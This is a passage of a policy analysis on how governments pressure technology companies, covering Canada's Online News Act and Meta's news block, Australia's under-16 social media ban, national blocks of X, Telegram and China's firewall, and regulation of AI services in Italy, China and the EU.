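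News outlets lost much more. *Old News, New Reality* (2024), a report by the Media Ecosystem Observatory at McGill University and the University of Toronto, measured the effects after a year of the ban. Canadian outlets had lost 85% of their engagement (likes, comments and shares) on Facebook and Instagram. They did not make up the loss on other platforms, and their total social media engagement fell by 43%. About 30% of local outlets previously active on social media had stopped posting. Canadians saw an estimated 11 million fewer news items a day on the two services, and only about a fifth of them knew that the ban existed.

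These figures measure attention, and the loss of revenue may have been larger or smaller. A small-town paper that reached readers mainly through Facebook probably suffered more than a national newspaper with paying subscribers. Meta was also showing less news in other countries, so some of the decline would have happened without the Act, but that trend could not plausibly explain an 85% fall in one year.

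### Meta's choice in figures

Rough figures can show why Meta refused to pay. In 2023 the Canadian government published draft rules that set the minimum payment at 4% of a company's estimated Canadian revenue, which it estimated would cost Google C$172 million a year and Facebook C$62 million. Law puts the number of Canadians on Facebook and Instagram at about 25 million, so Facebook's payment would come to about C$2.50 per user each year. Paying would have been cheaper for Meta only if removing news lost it more than C$62 million a year in advertising.

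The costs of the other options follow from the same estimate. If C$62 million is 4% of the relevant Canadian revenue, Meta would have lost about C$1.55 billion in revenue by leaving Canada. Canada has about 2% of the world economy, so if every other country had copied the rule in proportion to the size of its economy, Meta would have paid about C$3.1 billion a year in total (C$62 million divided by 0.02).

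| Meta's options | Approximate cost a year |
|---|---|
| Remove news and keep everything else | Close to nothing |
| Pay in Canada, and no other country copies the rule | C$62 million |
| Close the services in Canada | C$1.55 billion |
| Pay in Canada, and every other country copies the rule | C$3.1 billion |

Meta had reason to worry that some other countries would copy the rule, since Canada had itself followed Australia, which passed a similar law in 2021. Even if only one country in ten, weighted by economic size, had adopted it, Meta would have owed about C$310 million a year, five times the Canadian payment. But Meta could justify its decision without considering other countries, because removing news in Canada was cheaper than paying there.

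Google paid C$100 million, about 42% less than the estimated C$172 million. Its threat to remove news seems to have won it this discount, and the fixed sum protected it from open-ended negotiations with hundreds of publishers. But the threat didn't bring the price down to zero, because Google would also have lost something by removing news.

### Canada's retreat

In November 2026 Meta was still blocking news links in Canada, but it was talking to the government again. *Canada and Meta are talking again, but Facebook's news blackout remains* (Murray, 2026) also describes a case before the CRTC, Canada's broadcasting regulator. Politico reported that month, citing an anonymous official, that the two sides had been close to a deal before trade talks between Canada and the United States collapsed in August. As Law describes the reported terms, Meta would carry mainstream news again and pay nothing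 under the Act. It would also seek licences to use Canadian outlets' articles in its AI products, and would choose the outlets itself.

Paul Deegan, head of the publishers' association News Media Canada, told Law he was confident that the deal was only a rumour. But Rachel Curran, Meta's public policy director in Canada, told Politico that the dispute would "very likely" be settled through the trade talks and that Meta hoped to restore news by the end of the year. Heer (2026), in *Meta Pressures Canadian Government to Modify or Lift Online News Act*, thinks her remarks were a pressure tactic. He also points out that in 2025 Canada abandoned its digital services tax, which American technology companies also disliked.

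Unifor, a union that represents many Canadian media workers, wrote to the culture minister, Marc Miller, on 2 December to oppose an exemption (*Standing up for the Online News Act*, 2026). A parliamentary committee has recommended that the government defend the Online News Act in trade negotiations. Miller has said that the Act and a companion law on streaming "haven't worked in the time frame we hoped they would".

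Meanwhile, the government has begun to pay more of the cost itself. Geist (2026), in *From Making Web Giants Pay to Paying Media Giants*, calculates that the 2026 budget contains about C$1.5 billion of new or renewed support for culture and news, including half a billion in tax credits for journalists' wages. He concludes that Canada has largely abandoned its strategy of making the platforms pay. The total covers much more than news, so it isn't directly comparable with Google's C$100 million, but it shows that the government now pays for most of the support.

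Changes in search may make what remains of the Act ineffective. Google now answers many searches with AI-written text instead of a list of links, and the Act, which is about links, does not clearly cover that text. Law expects Google to raise this when its deal expires in 2029.

### Australia's minimum age of 16

On 10 December 2025 Australia became the first country to set a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts. Companies must take "reasonable steps" to stop younger children from having accounts, or risk a fine of up to A$49.5 million (about US$34.5 million). Children and parents face no penalty. The regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, considers that the rule covers ten services: Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube.

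Companies cannot defeat this rule by withdrawing their services from children, because that is what it requires. A company could protest only by closing its service to Australian adults as well, which would cost it nearly all its Australian revenue. None of the ten left. The Australian government openly used the threat of lost sales, telling the companies that "if you want to do business in Australia, you must obey Australian laws".

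eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026) reports that the companies quickly removed or restricted accounts, reaching about 4.7 million by mid-December 2025, and had stopped more than 300,000 others by March. Australia has only around two million children aged 10 to 15, so these figures must include many duplicate and unused accounts. Meta said on 6 December 2026 that it had barred access to 1,536,000 accounts on Facebook and Instagram, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026).

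Surveys of children give a better idea of the effect. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) surveyed the same 803 children aged 10 to 15, and their parents, shortly before the rule took effect and again about three months later.

| Share of children aged 10 to 15 | Nov–Dec 2025 | Mar–Apr 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on at least one of the ten services | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used at least one of the ten in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
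| Had a YouTube account | 33.2% | 23.3% |
| Had a TikTok account | 28.2% | 21.7% |
| Had a Snapchat account | 28.6% | 23.3% |
| Had an Instagram account | 21.6% | 19.3% |
| Had a Facebook account | 12.4% | 11.2% |
| Used Pinterest, which the rule does not cover | 16.6% | 21.8% |

The fall in the first row would require about one in five children with an account to have lost every account. Use fell much less, because children can watch YouTube without logging in or borrow an older brother's phone. The changes for Instagram and Facebook are too small to be statistically significant, although Meta was already removing hundreds of thousands of accounts. Children may have had several accounts each, or opened new ones as fast as Meta closed the old ones.

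Most Australian children who kept their accounts did so because the services had not checked their age. Among those who still had an account, 50.2% said that the service had not yet asked them to confirm their age, 18.2% said that it had guessed their age wrongly, and 37.1% had listed their age as 16 or over. Few had used a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection seem to come from another country, although Johnson and Post expected determined users to defeat border controls in this way.

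Other studies found much the same. Researchers at the University of Newcastle in Australia followed 408 adolescents and found that more than 85% of those under 16 still used the restricted services three months after the rule began, according to EducationHQ. Data published in August showed that teenagers' use of TikTok had fallen by one percentage point. An earlier eSafety survey of 898 parents was more hopeful, finding that account ownership fell from 49.7% to 31.3%. But parents don't always know what their children use, and in the survey of children, the share of parents who were unaware that their child had recently used social media rose from 23.3% to 33.3% after the rule took effect.

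None of these surveys had a comparison group in a country without the rule. They may slightly understate the rule's effect, because the children were a few months older at the second interview and older children use social media more. Children's expectations may also be changing, as the share who agreed that most children their age use social media fell from 85.1% to 74.0%. If children mainly want accounts because their friends have them, that change could eventually matter more than the first round of account removals. So far, 65.4% of the children said the rule had made no difference to them, and eSafety found no increase in family conflict and little change in wellbeing.

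### Enforcing the age limit

The regulator blames the companies. It reported in March 2026 that some services let children repeat an age check until they passed, and that parents often had no effective way to report a child's account. It opened investigations into Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube and hoped to decide on at least some of them by the middle of the year. By 20 October it had not filed a case. The communications minister, Anika Wells, told Bloomberg the regulator was preparing to take all five services to the Federal Court (relayed by Stanciuc in *Social media ban*, 2026).

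The wording of the law partly explains the delay. To prove an offence, the regulator must show that the company failed to take reasonable steps, not just that a child has an account. A court will then have to decide what was reasonable, given the technology and the service. The regulator needs evidence of how each company's age checks work, and only the company has most of it. In June the government proposed powers to demand documents from the platforms and from the firms that supply age checks and app stores. By October Wells said that the regulator was using new powers to build its case.

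The maximum fine of US$34.5 million is small for companies of this size. At its 2024 rate of sales, Meta takes in that much in less than two hours. Checking every user's age properly could cost it more than the fine if annoyed adults stopped using the service. The government evidently saw the problem, and in June it announced that it would double the maximum to A$99 million (AdNews, *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban*, 2026). A Senate committee supported higher penalties in August (So, *Senate committee backs bill boosting eSafety commissioner authority*, 2026), but the Associated Press still gave the maximum as A$49.5 million in November.

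The pressure may have worked before any court case. In August Meta said it had removed access to more than 750,000 accounts, and by early December its total had doubled. Meta credits easier reporting for parents, stronger blocks on children who sign up again, and AI that looks for clues to age in users' posts, such as birthday parties and school grades. It had strong reasons to improve its record while the regulator was preparing a case against it. The removals don't show whether fewer children now use Facebook and Instagram, but eSafety's later surveys should help to answer that.

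Meta also argues that platforms remove teenagers inconsistently and that Apple and Google should supply one reliable age signal through phones or app stores. That would spare Meta much of the cost of checking ages and much of the blame when checks fail. It might also work better, since a child would have to pass one check instead of a separate one for each platform.

The High Court, Australia's highest, could still strike down the law. ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026) reports that the court heard two challenges on 3 and 4 November 2026, one from the Digital Freedom Project, a Sydney rights group, and one from Reddit. Both argue that the ban restricts political expression, which the constitution protects by implication. The government's lawyer called the ban a modest and justified limit.

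Australia has gone further. On 25 November Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act, which requires online services, including games and AI chatbots, to reduce foreseeable harm before it happens. Companies that fail to do so could face fines of billions of dollars (McGuirk (2026), in *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk*). The American government warned that the law would lead to censorship, much as it had warned about the EU's Digital Services Act. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, promised to repeal the law if his party wins the 2028 election, so domestic politics may threaten it more than American pressure does.

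### Other countries follow Australia

Other governments began copying the age limit before anyone knew whether it worked. In November 2025, a few weeks before the Australian rule took effect, Denmark announced plans for a minimum age of 15 and Malaysia for one of 16. The lower house of the French parliament voted for a limit of 15 in January 2026. These governments followed Australia without pressure from it, because they had similar worries about children and Australia had shown that the companies would start closing accounts instead of leaving. Wells is now trying to organise the interested countries into an alliance, which would make it harder for a company to punish any one of them.

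Canada joined them in June 2026, when its government introduced a bill requiring social media platforms to ban children under 16 (Karadeglija (2026), in *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies*). In the same fortnight, the government moved to block rules that would have made streaming companies help pay for Canadian content. Meta could respond to the Online News Act by removing the news Canada wanted it to pay for, but withdrawing its service from children would gain it nothing here, because the bill would require exactly that.

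## Blocking a service outright in Brazil, Russia and China

A government can order internet providers to block a service for everyone in the country. Brazil did this to X in August 2024, and X met all of Brazil's conditions in less than six weeks. Russia tried to block the messaging app Telegram in 2018 and gave up two years later, but in the meantime it began building equipment to block services more effectively. China has run a national filter since 2003. Some users got around every one of these blocks. When the blocks had an effect, it was because most people didn't bother to get around them or because the company wanted its users back.

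### How a block works

When somebody opens a website, their device first asks a directory server, often run by the internet provider, for the site's IP address. It then connects to that address. If the connection is secure, the device sends the site's name in a first message before encryption starts. A government that can give orders to internet providers can interfere at each of these steps. *TSPU*, a study of Russian filtering equipment by Xue, Mixon-Baca and colleagues (2022), lists the common methods. Some governments also give orders to app stores.

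| Method | What happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| False directory answers | The provider's directory gives a wrong address for the site | Users can switch to a foreign directory |
| Address blocking | The provider drops all traffic to listed IP addresses | The service can move, and unrelated services may share the address |
| Traffic inspection | Equipment reads the site's name in the greeting and cuts the connection | Users or apps can disguise the greeting |
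| App-store removal | Apple and Google stop offering the app | Copies already on people's phones still work |

Inspection equipment can also slow a connection instead of cutting it, which is called throttling. Users find throttling hard to prove because a busy network looks much the same.

A VPN bypasses the first three methods because the provider can see only an encrypted connection to the VPN's server. Governments that are serious about blocking therefore target VPNs too. Russia's regulator said in February 2026 that it had blocked 469 VPNs, according to Human Rights Watch's *Russia* (2026).

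### X in Brazil

X did not comply with orders from Justice Alexandre de Moraes of Brazil's Supreme Court to remove certain users, and it withdrew its legal representatives from Brazil. On 30 August 2024 Moraes ordered the service suspended nationwide until X obeyed the court's orders, paid its fines and named a representative. Zanin (2024), another judge's vote in the case, sets out these terms and a fine of R$50,000 a day (about $9,000) for anyone who used a VPN to reach X. Moraes also ordered Apple and Google to remove X and VPN apps from their stores, but he suspended that part of the order the same day (Moraes, 2024).

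Blocking X did not get its fines paid, so Moraes turned to Starlink, a satellite internet provider also controlled by Elon Musk. He froze both companies' Brazilian accounts, reasoning that firms with the same owner are jointly liable. On 11 September he had R$18.35 million (about $3.3 million) moved from the accounts to the treasury. According to Congresso em Foco's *Rede social X foi suspensa pelo ministro Alexandre de Moraes*, R$11.07 million of that, about 60%, came from Starlink, which had no part in the original dispute. The European Commission used similar reasoning a year later when it held Musk and his holding companies liable for X's fine.

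X eventually paid about R$28.6 million in fines, according to A Gazeta do Acre's *Moraes autoriza X a voltar a operar no Brasil* (2024). Global Voices' *Brazil's Supreme Court lifts suspension of X after Musk backs down* (2024) reports that Moraes lifted the suspension on 8 October, after the company agreed to obey Brazilian court orders, and that some providers took another day to restore access.

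The frozen money and the block both put pressure on Musk, but the block probably mattered more. JURIST's *Brazil justice unblocks X and Starlink bank accounts* (2024) reports that the court unfroze the accounts once it had taken the R$18.35 million. X was still offline nearly four weeks later, when it had met the remaining conditions. By then it mainly stood to regain its Brazilian audience, which Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024), the transcript of a Senate hearing, puts at 22 million users.

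### Russia's first attempt to block Telegram

In July 2017 Russia's security service, the FSB, demanded the keys to decrypt all Telegram messages under a 2016 law. Telegram answered that it could not supply them, because the keys to its secret chats exist only on users' devices. Its lawyer published a photograph of a mocking reply from the founder, Pavel Durov, with two metal keys enclosed. Roskomnadzor, the internet regulator, began blocking the app on 16 April 2018. *The Telegram ban* (Ermoshina and Musiani, 2021) describes these events, drawing on interviews with 23 Russian engineers, internet providers, journalists and activists.

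The Russian regulator Roskomnadzor tried to block Telegram by its IP addresses. Telegram kept moving to new ones on Amazon and Google servers, so Roskomnadzor blocked whole ranges, about 18 million addresses. The engineer Leonid Evdokimov found that Telegram was using 18 of the three million blocked Amazon addresses. Meanwhile, Russians had trouble opening YouTube and Google Translate, and some large Russian sites went down for a day or two. More than 46,000 people had complained to Roskomnadzor by 25 April. One property company estimated its losses at five million roubles after ten days without its website.

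The system was also easy to manipulate. The blocklist was full of expired domain names, and in May Evdokimov used its weaknesses to spell out "Digital Resistance" in Morse code on a public graph of blocked addresses. The regulator then cleaned up its list.

Telegram was never completely offline. Many small providers refused to block it or only pretended to, and government bodies kept their own Telegram channels. By Telegram's own figures, its Russian audience doubled during the ban. The audience might have grown as fast anyway, but the ban seems to have helped, because opposition activists saw it as proof that Durov did not work with the police.

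The government lifted the ban in June 2020, and Roskomnadzor said that Durov had agreed to cooperate against terrorism and extremism. But Telegram had deleted almost 5,000 chats and channels allegedly run by terrorist groups by June 2017, before the ban. Russia never got the keys and does not appear to have gained anything else.

### Inspection equipment and the slowing of Twitter

Until 2019 Roskomnadzor published a list of banned sites and left each provider to block them in its own way. A law signed that May required providers to install inspection boxes that the regulator supplies and controls remotely. In the University of Michigan's *How Russia’s online censorship could jeopardize internet freedom worldwide* (2019), the computer scientist Roya Ensafi put the cost at a few thousand dollars per box. China had spent far longer building a filter at the main junctions of its network. Russia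 has thousands of private providers and few such junctions, so it put the boxes close to users. By 2022 Xue and colleagues had tested about four million connections and found over a million of them, in 650 networks, behind the boxes.

The first large test was Twitter. On 10 March 2021 Roskomnadzor said that 3,168 tweets with illegal content were still online and that it would slow the site on all mobile devices and half of desktop devices (Global Voices' *Russian internet regulator Roskomnadzor throttles Twitter loading speeds* (2021)). In *Throttling Twitter*, Xue, Ramesh and colleagues (2021) recorded the download of a 383-kilobyte picture from Twitter. They then replayed it from their own server to eight connections in Russia, once as recorded and once with the data scrambled so that no inspection box could recognise it. On seven of the eight, the unscrambled copy ran at only 130 to 150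 kilobits a second, at which speed the picture takes more than 20 seconds to load.

For the first day, the boxes also slowed unrelated sites because they looked for any site name containing "t.co", Twitter's address for shortened links. Those letters also occur in reddit.com and microsoft.com.

By mid-May Twitter had removed 91% of the content that Roskomnadzor wanted taken down, according to the regulator. Roskomnadzor then restored normal speed on landlines but kept mobile connections slow. Xue and colleagues consider this proof that throttling works. Throttling probably did help, but Roskomnadzor had also fined Twitter 8.9 million roubles and threatened to block it completely.

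Twitter's compliance did not keep it available in Russia for long. Providers began slowing it again on 26 February 2022, two days after the invasion of Ukraine, and had blocked it by 4 March, when they also began blocking Facebook (OONI, *New blocks emerge in Russia amid war in Ukraine*, 2022). A government that blocks a company indefinitely loses its leverage over it, because it has no more access to take away. In Brazil, Justice Alexandre de Moraes avoided this by stating what X had to do to return.

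### Telegram and WhatsApp since 2025

Russia's newer campaign instead aims to move people to a messaging app that the state can supervise. VK, a company closely tied to the government, created the app, MAX, in March 2025. Since that autumn, shops have had to sell phones and tablets with MAX already installed. Schools and universities had to move their messages to it, and some people reported that they could not use the state's online services without it. By February 2026, MAX had 77.5 million monthly users in Russia, compared with 95.7 million for Telegram and 80.3 million for WhatsApp.

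Meanwhile, the authorities blocked calls on the other two apps in August 2025 and began slowing Telegram in February 2026. By April, Telegram no longer worked without a VPN, according to a Moscow Times opinion article, *By Blocking Telegram, the Kremlin Is Shooting Itself in the Foot* (2026). Some Russians then tried South Korea's KakaoTalk and Turkey's BiP. Both had disruptions by the end of July, although that report comes from a Ukrainian government agency (InternetUA's *У Росії блокують месенджери, що стали альтернативою Telegram* (2026)).

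It is unclear how many people stopped using the blocked apps. In June, *WhatsApp минус 43%, Telegram минус 49%* (Antipov, 2026) reported that WhatsApp and Telegram had each lost nearly half their audience. In October, BFM.ru's *Российская аудитория WhatsApp начала расти в этом году впервые после начала блокировки* (2026) reported that WhatsApp's audience was a third below its level before the blocks but had been growing since July, and that Telegram's was 26% higher than a year earlier. If both reports were right, Telegram's audience must have roughly doubled in four months.

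The audience figures may be counting different things. The October figures for WhatsApp cover only Android devices, according to an October 2026 CNews report, and a counter that locates people by IP address would miss Russians who connect through a foreign VPN. CNews' *Блокировки нипочем. Рекламодатели увеличивают бюджеты в Telegram* (2026) reports that advertisers were still increasing their Telegram budgets in June, so they evidently thought the audience was there. WhatsApp seems to have lost at least a third of its users, but I would not put a number on Telegram's losses.

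Even if most people kept Telegram, the Russian government has brought tens of millions onto MAX. Pre-installation and compulsion probably did more than blocking to move people to MAX, since it had reached 77.5 million users before Telegram stopped working.

### What China's filter achieves

China's filter, usually called the Great Firewall, covers foreign websites. Chinese platforms delete sensitive posts themselves, partly on orders from the Communist Party's Propaganda Department. In 2015–2017 the filter blocked 12 of the world's 100 most visited sites, including Google, YouTube and Facebook, and nine of the 20 most visited news sites. Tools for getting round it cost between nothing and $25 a month, but only about 3% of internet users regularly bought them. The government can shut down VPNs and cuts off some cheaper ones during the national parliament's annual meeting in March, but it tolerates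 many the rest of the time, presumably because businesses need them.

The usual assumption was that people behind the filter wanted foreign news and could not get it. The economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang tested this with a randomised experiment in *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019). Their 2018 draft gives the full design.

In November 2015, researchers recruited 1,807 undergraduates at two Beijing universities, without mentioning censorship. They set aside the 331 who already used tools to get round the filter and divided the other 1,476 at random. Two-thirds got a fast, premium tool free for 18 months. For four months, the researchers also encouraged two-thirds of each group, with or without the tool, to read foreign news. They sent newsletters about blocked sites for the first two months, then four short quizzes worth $2.50 each over the next two, with answers on the front page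 of the *New York Times* Chinese edition. They logged the foreign sites that students visited through the tool, with names removed.

Of the 313 students who got only the tool, 55% activated it, whereas 86% of the students who won a free subscription to a Chinese video service activated that within a week. Just under three-quarters of those who activated the tool kept using it. These regular users mostly visited Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. Fewer than 5% of them, or about 2% of everyone offered the tool, read foreign news more than twice a week.

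The 650 students who also got encouragement were 14 percentage points more likely to activate the tool. The newsletters changed little, but during the quizzes those with an active account spent an average of 5.6 minutes a week on the *New York Times*, and they kept reading after the payments stopped. When the free period ended, 23% paid to renew. The students also became 42.4% more likely to know about the 2014 protests in Hong Kong and 21.3% less trusting of the government, according to SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*. They were 64% more likely to plan to study abroad, but no more likely to plan to protest.

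Fear does not explain the low interest well, because 77% of the men and 62% of the women used the tool to visit pornographic sites even though they knew it recorded their browsing. Chen and Yang think that the students underestimated the value of foreign news because they had never read it. If so, the filter works mainly by keeping people from forming a habit, and it can stay effective even if it lets a good deal through. In their simulation, giving many more students free access changed little, but also encouraging all of them to read foreign news would have spread sensitive news through the whole student population.

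The participants were mostly students at an elite university, and the experiment ended in 2017. The effects could be smaller than in the general population because the students were better informed and came from richer families, or larger because they were more curious and technically skilled.

The experiment also suggests why Russia has had more trouble than China. People did not miss a newspaper they had never read, but Russians had tens of millions of conversations and subscriptions on Telegram. China's sudden block of Instagram in September 2014 produced a similar reaction. Research by Hobbs and Roberts, which Chen and Yang cite, found that many users got tools to keep using Instagram and then visited other blocked sites for the first time.

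### Costs and objections

Blocking a service cuts off everyone who uses it, including people who did nothing wrong. In Brazil, senators held a hearing on the economic damage within two weeks of the suspension. In Russia, the block on Telegram inconvenienced the armed forces as well as businesses and ordinary users, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026). After the 2018 block, about 150 organisations filed complaints over collateral damage, and some cases reached the European Court of Human Rights.

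Blocking can also expose people to surveillance by pushing them towards less private services. MAX does not use end-to-end encryption, and its privacy policy allows it to share chat logs, contacts and location with the authorities, according to the International Press Institute (IPI). Researchers found that its Android version checks whether the user has a VPN. MAX has denied such claims. VPNs also carry risks, because their operators can see which sites customers visit, as Chen and Yang could. *Censorship Chokepoints* (2025) cites research that found some VPN services redirecting or blocking their users' traffic.

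Brazilian lawyers objected less to the suspension of X than to the fine on people who used VPNs. Justice Luiz Fux voted for the suspension but said it should not reach people and companies who had taken no part in the case (Brasil de Fato). The national bar association asked the court to review the fine (Nunes Marques, 2024, *Arguição de Descumprimento de Preceito Fundamental 1.190*). The Novo party challenged the whole block and the freezing of Starlink's assets, which extended to vehicles, boats and aircraft (Supremo Tribunal Federal, 2024).

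Human Rights Watch argues that Russia's blocks fail the test in international law, which requires a restriction on speech to have a legal basis and a legitimate aim, and to be the least intrusive way of achieving that aim. Brazil at least had a panel of judges confirm its order to block X, and lifted the block once X had met the published conditions. Since February 2026 the FSB has been able to make Russian providers cut off internet and phone connections without a court order, on grounds that the president decides.

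## What governments have so far made AI companies do

In 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI had no recognised office in the EU and could have ignored the order, as Clearview did, but it closed ChatGPT to Italy within two days. Italians lost access for most of April, although nobody had told internet providers to block the service.

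Governments have made AI companies change sign-up pages, privacy settings and, in China, the answers that chatbots give. They have had much less success in finding out what the companies do in their laboratories. Two incidents in the summer of 2026 showed how heavily regulators depend on the companies for that information.

### Italy and ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, used an emergency power against OpenAI, citing the fault, the lack of a legal basis for training on personal data, and the absence of age checks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023).

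On 11 April the regulator set its conditions for lifting the order, which the Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023) lists. OpenAI had to:

- explain how it used personal data before people signed up;
- ask Italian users to declare that they were adults, and have a proper age-verification system working by 30 September;
- let anyone, including people who had never used ChatGPT, correct or erase false statements about themselves and object to the use of their data in training;
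- run a public information campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the web by 15 May.

OpenAI restored ChatGPT in Italy on 28 April, after adding a new privacy notice and a form for opting out of training. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI made the changes across Europe. According to ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023), it also gave some of the new information to people outside Europe. The order therefore had effects outside Italy, but the Garante later accused OpenAI of failing to run the information campaign as ordered and of lacking adequate age checks.

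The effect of Italy's order on privacy is hard to judge, because there seem to be no public figures on how many people opted out. Researchers have mostly studied the side effects. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) used GitHub records to compare software developers in Italy with those in Austria and France. Developers who listed an employer or other organisation had about a 2.4% chance of publishing a new version of their software on an average day. In Italy that chance fell by about half on the first two working days of the ban, then recovered. Total activity on the site did not clearly change, and developers who listed no organisation showed no effect, so the ban probably did less harm than a halving suggests. A later study, *Beyond Code* (2025), found an 8.7% fall in Italian developers' productivity in the first week. Searches for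 VPNs rose in Italy, so some people were evidently getting round the ban.

### The fine that a Rome court annulled

The investigation continued, and in November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month advertising campaign about data rights. In March 2026 a Rome court annulled both. The court found that the Garante no longer had the power to rule, so it did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR.

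PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) explains why the court threw out the fine. Under the GDPR, a company answers for its cross-border business to the regulator of the member state where it has its main European office. OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary in March 2023, four days after the fault, and Ireland's regulator recognised it as OpenAI's European base in February 2024. The case should then have moved to Dublin, as other countries' investigations of OpenAI did.

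Unlike Clearview, OpenAI had provided a guarantee for the full €15 million, so Italy could have collected the fine if it had won. OpenAI's Irish office gave European regulators leverage over the company, but it also took the case away from the regulator most willing to pursue it. The campaign group noyb said in 2025 that Ireland had collected only 0.6% of the fines it had imposed, with billions of euros still under appeal. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) notes that the Italian fine was Europe's only final GDPR decision about the launch of ChatGPT.

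The changes OpenAI made in 2023 did not depend on the fine, and the judgment did not require the company to undo them. Irish officials have also changed what companies do without fining them. In June 2024 Meta agreed to pause its plan to train AI models on Europeans' public posts, and it resumed almost a year later with clearer notices and an easier way to object. X agreed to stop using European posts to train Grok after the Irish regulator took it to court in August 2024.

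### Italy and DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek, a chatbot that millions had just downloaded, what they did with personal data. The companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante (2025) called this reply "entirely unsatisfactory" and ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data.

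DeepSeek disappeared from the Italian app stores, but people who already had the app could still use it, and the website stayed online (Longo, in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)*). The law firm Bird & Bird, in *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing*, reports that the companies had removed the app before the regulator issued its order, so the regulator's questions seem to have achieved more than the order.

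Italy's ban on DeepSeek was still in force in March 2026. Cross-Border Data Forum describes DeepSeek as effectively excluded from the Italian market, but that overstates the ban's effect if the website still worked. OpenAI wanted Italian customers and a good reputation in Europe, whereas DeepSeek had said it had no business in Italy to protect. DeepSeek also publishes its models' trained parameters, so other companies can offer the same models to Italians whatever DeepSeek does.

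### Registration and labels in China

China makes companies get approval before they launch. Its rules on generative AI have applied since August 2023 to services offered to the public in mainland China. Any such service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. A technical standard from February 2024 requires companies to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Their model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot avoid every sensitive subject.

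The regulator reported that 302 services had registered by the end of 2024, including the main chatbots of the large Chinese technology companies. Those companies depend on the Chinese market and on official goodwill, so they have little choice. Smaller operators comply less. The regulator said it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products in the first phase of a 2025 campaign, whose targets included unregistered services. Nobody outside the regulator can say what share of all products that was.

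China's rules have clearly affected what chatbots say about Chinese politics. They exempt services that companies do not offer to the public in China, but they still have some effect abroad, because a model trained for the Chinese market can refuse the same questions wherever people run it. Developers outside China can remove these refusals fairly easily. In February 2025, a few weeks after DeepSeek published R1, the American company Perplexity released a retrained version that answered questions the original avoided.

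Since September 2025, China has required companies to put a visible label on AI-generated text, pictures, sound and video, and a hidden one in the file's data. Social media platforms must look for the hidden label and warn users when they find it. Large platforms such as WeChat and Douyin introduced labelling tools, but a user can remove the hidden label by taking a screenshot. Counting labels would not show how much AI-generated material circulates without one.

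### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, binds companies established in the EU and foreign companies that sell AI there. It also covers a foreign provider with no European customers if people in the EU use its system's output. The worst breaches carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The EU AI Act's heaviest duties fall on "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applications or scoring people for credit. Those duties were due to begin in August 2026, but in June the European Parliament adopted amendments, known as the AI Omnibus, that postponed them. The table combines the original timetable with dates from the European Commission's *AI Act* and Mills (2026), *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*.

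| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Eight bans, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work |
| August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | Duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI, and the Commission's power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models |
| December 2026 | Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse images |
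| December 2027 (originally August 2026) | Duties on most high-risk uses |
| August 2028 (originally August 2027) | Duties on high-risk AI built into regulated products |

General-purpose models, like those behind ChatGPT, can do many tasks. Their developers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks, reduce them, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

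OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed a voluntary code in 2025 that sets out how to meet these duties, while Meta refused. Signing is early evidence of compliance, but the Commission's AI Office has only been able to punish breaches since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models itself and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover. *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a board of national regulators discussed enforcement priorities and recent AI incidents in September. It is too early to expect results, since the first fine under the Digital Services Act came more than two years after its strictest rules began to apply.

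After European companies complained about the burden, lawmakers gave them another 16 months to comply, before most of the high-risk duties had taken effect. Raposo (2026), a critic who thinks the Act demands too much, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* because the duties mostly survive. The EU also made the law stricter in one respect by adding the ban on AI-made sexual images after the Grok scandal.

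### What company reports can show about the Act's reach

The best-known evidence that the AI Act is changing conduct abroad is the Thomson Reuters Foundation's analysis of public AI disclosures by almost 3,000 companies. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, reports that nearly half of the companies citing the Act are headquartered outside the EU. More of them are based in the United States than in any other non-EU country.

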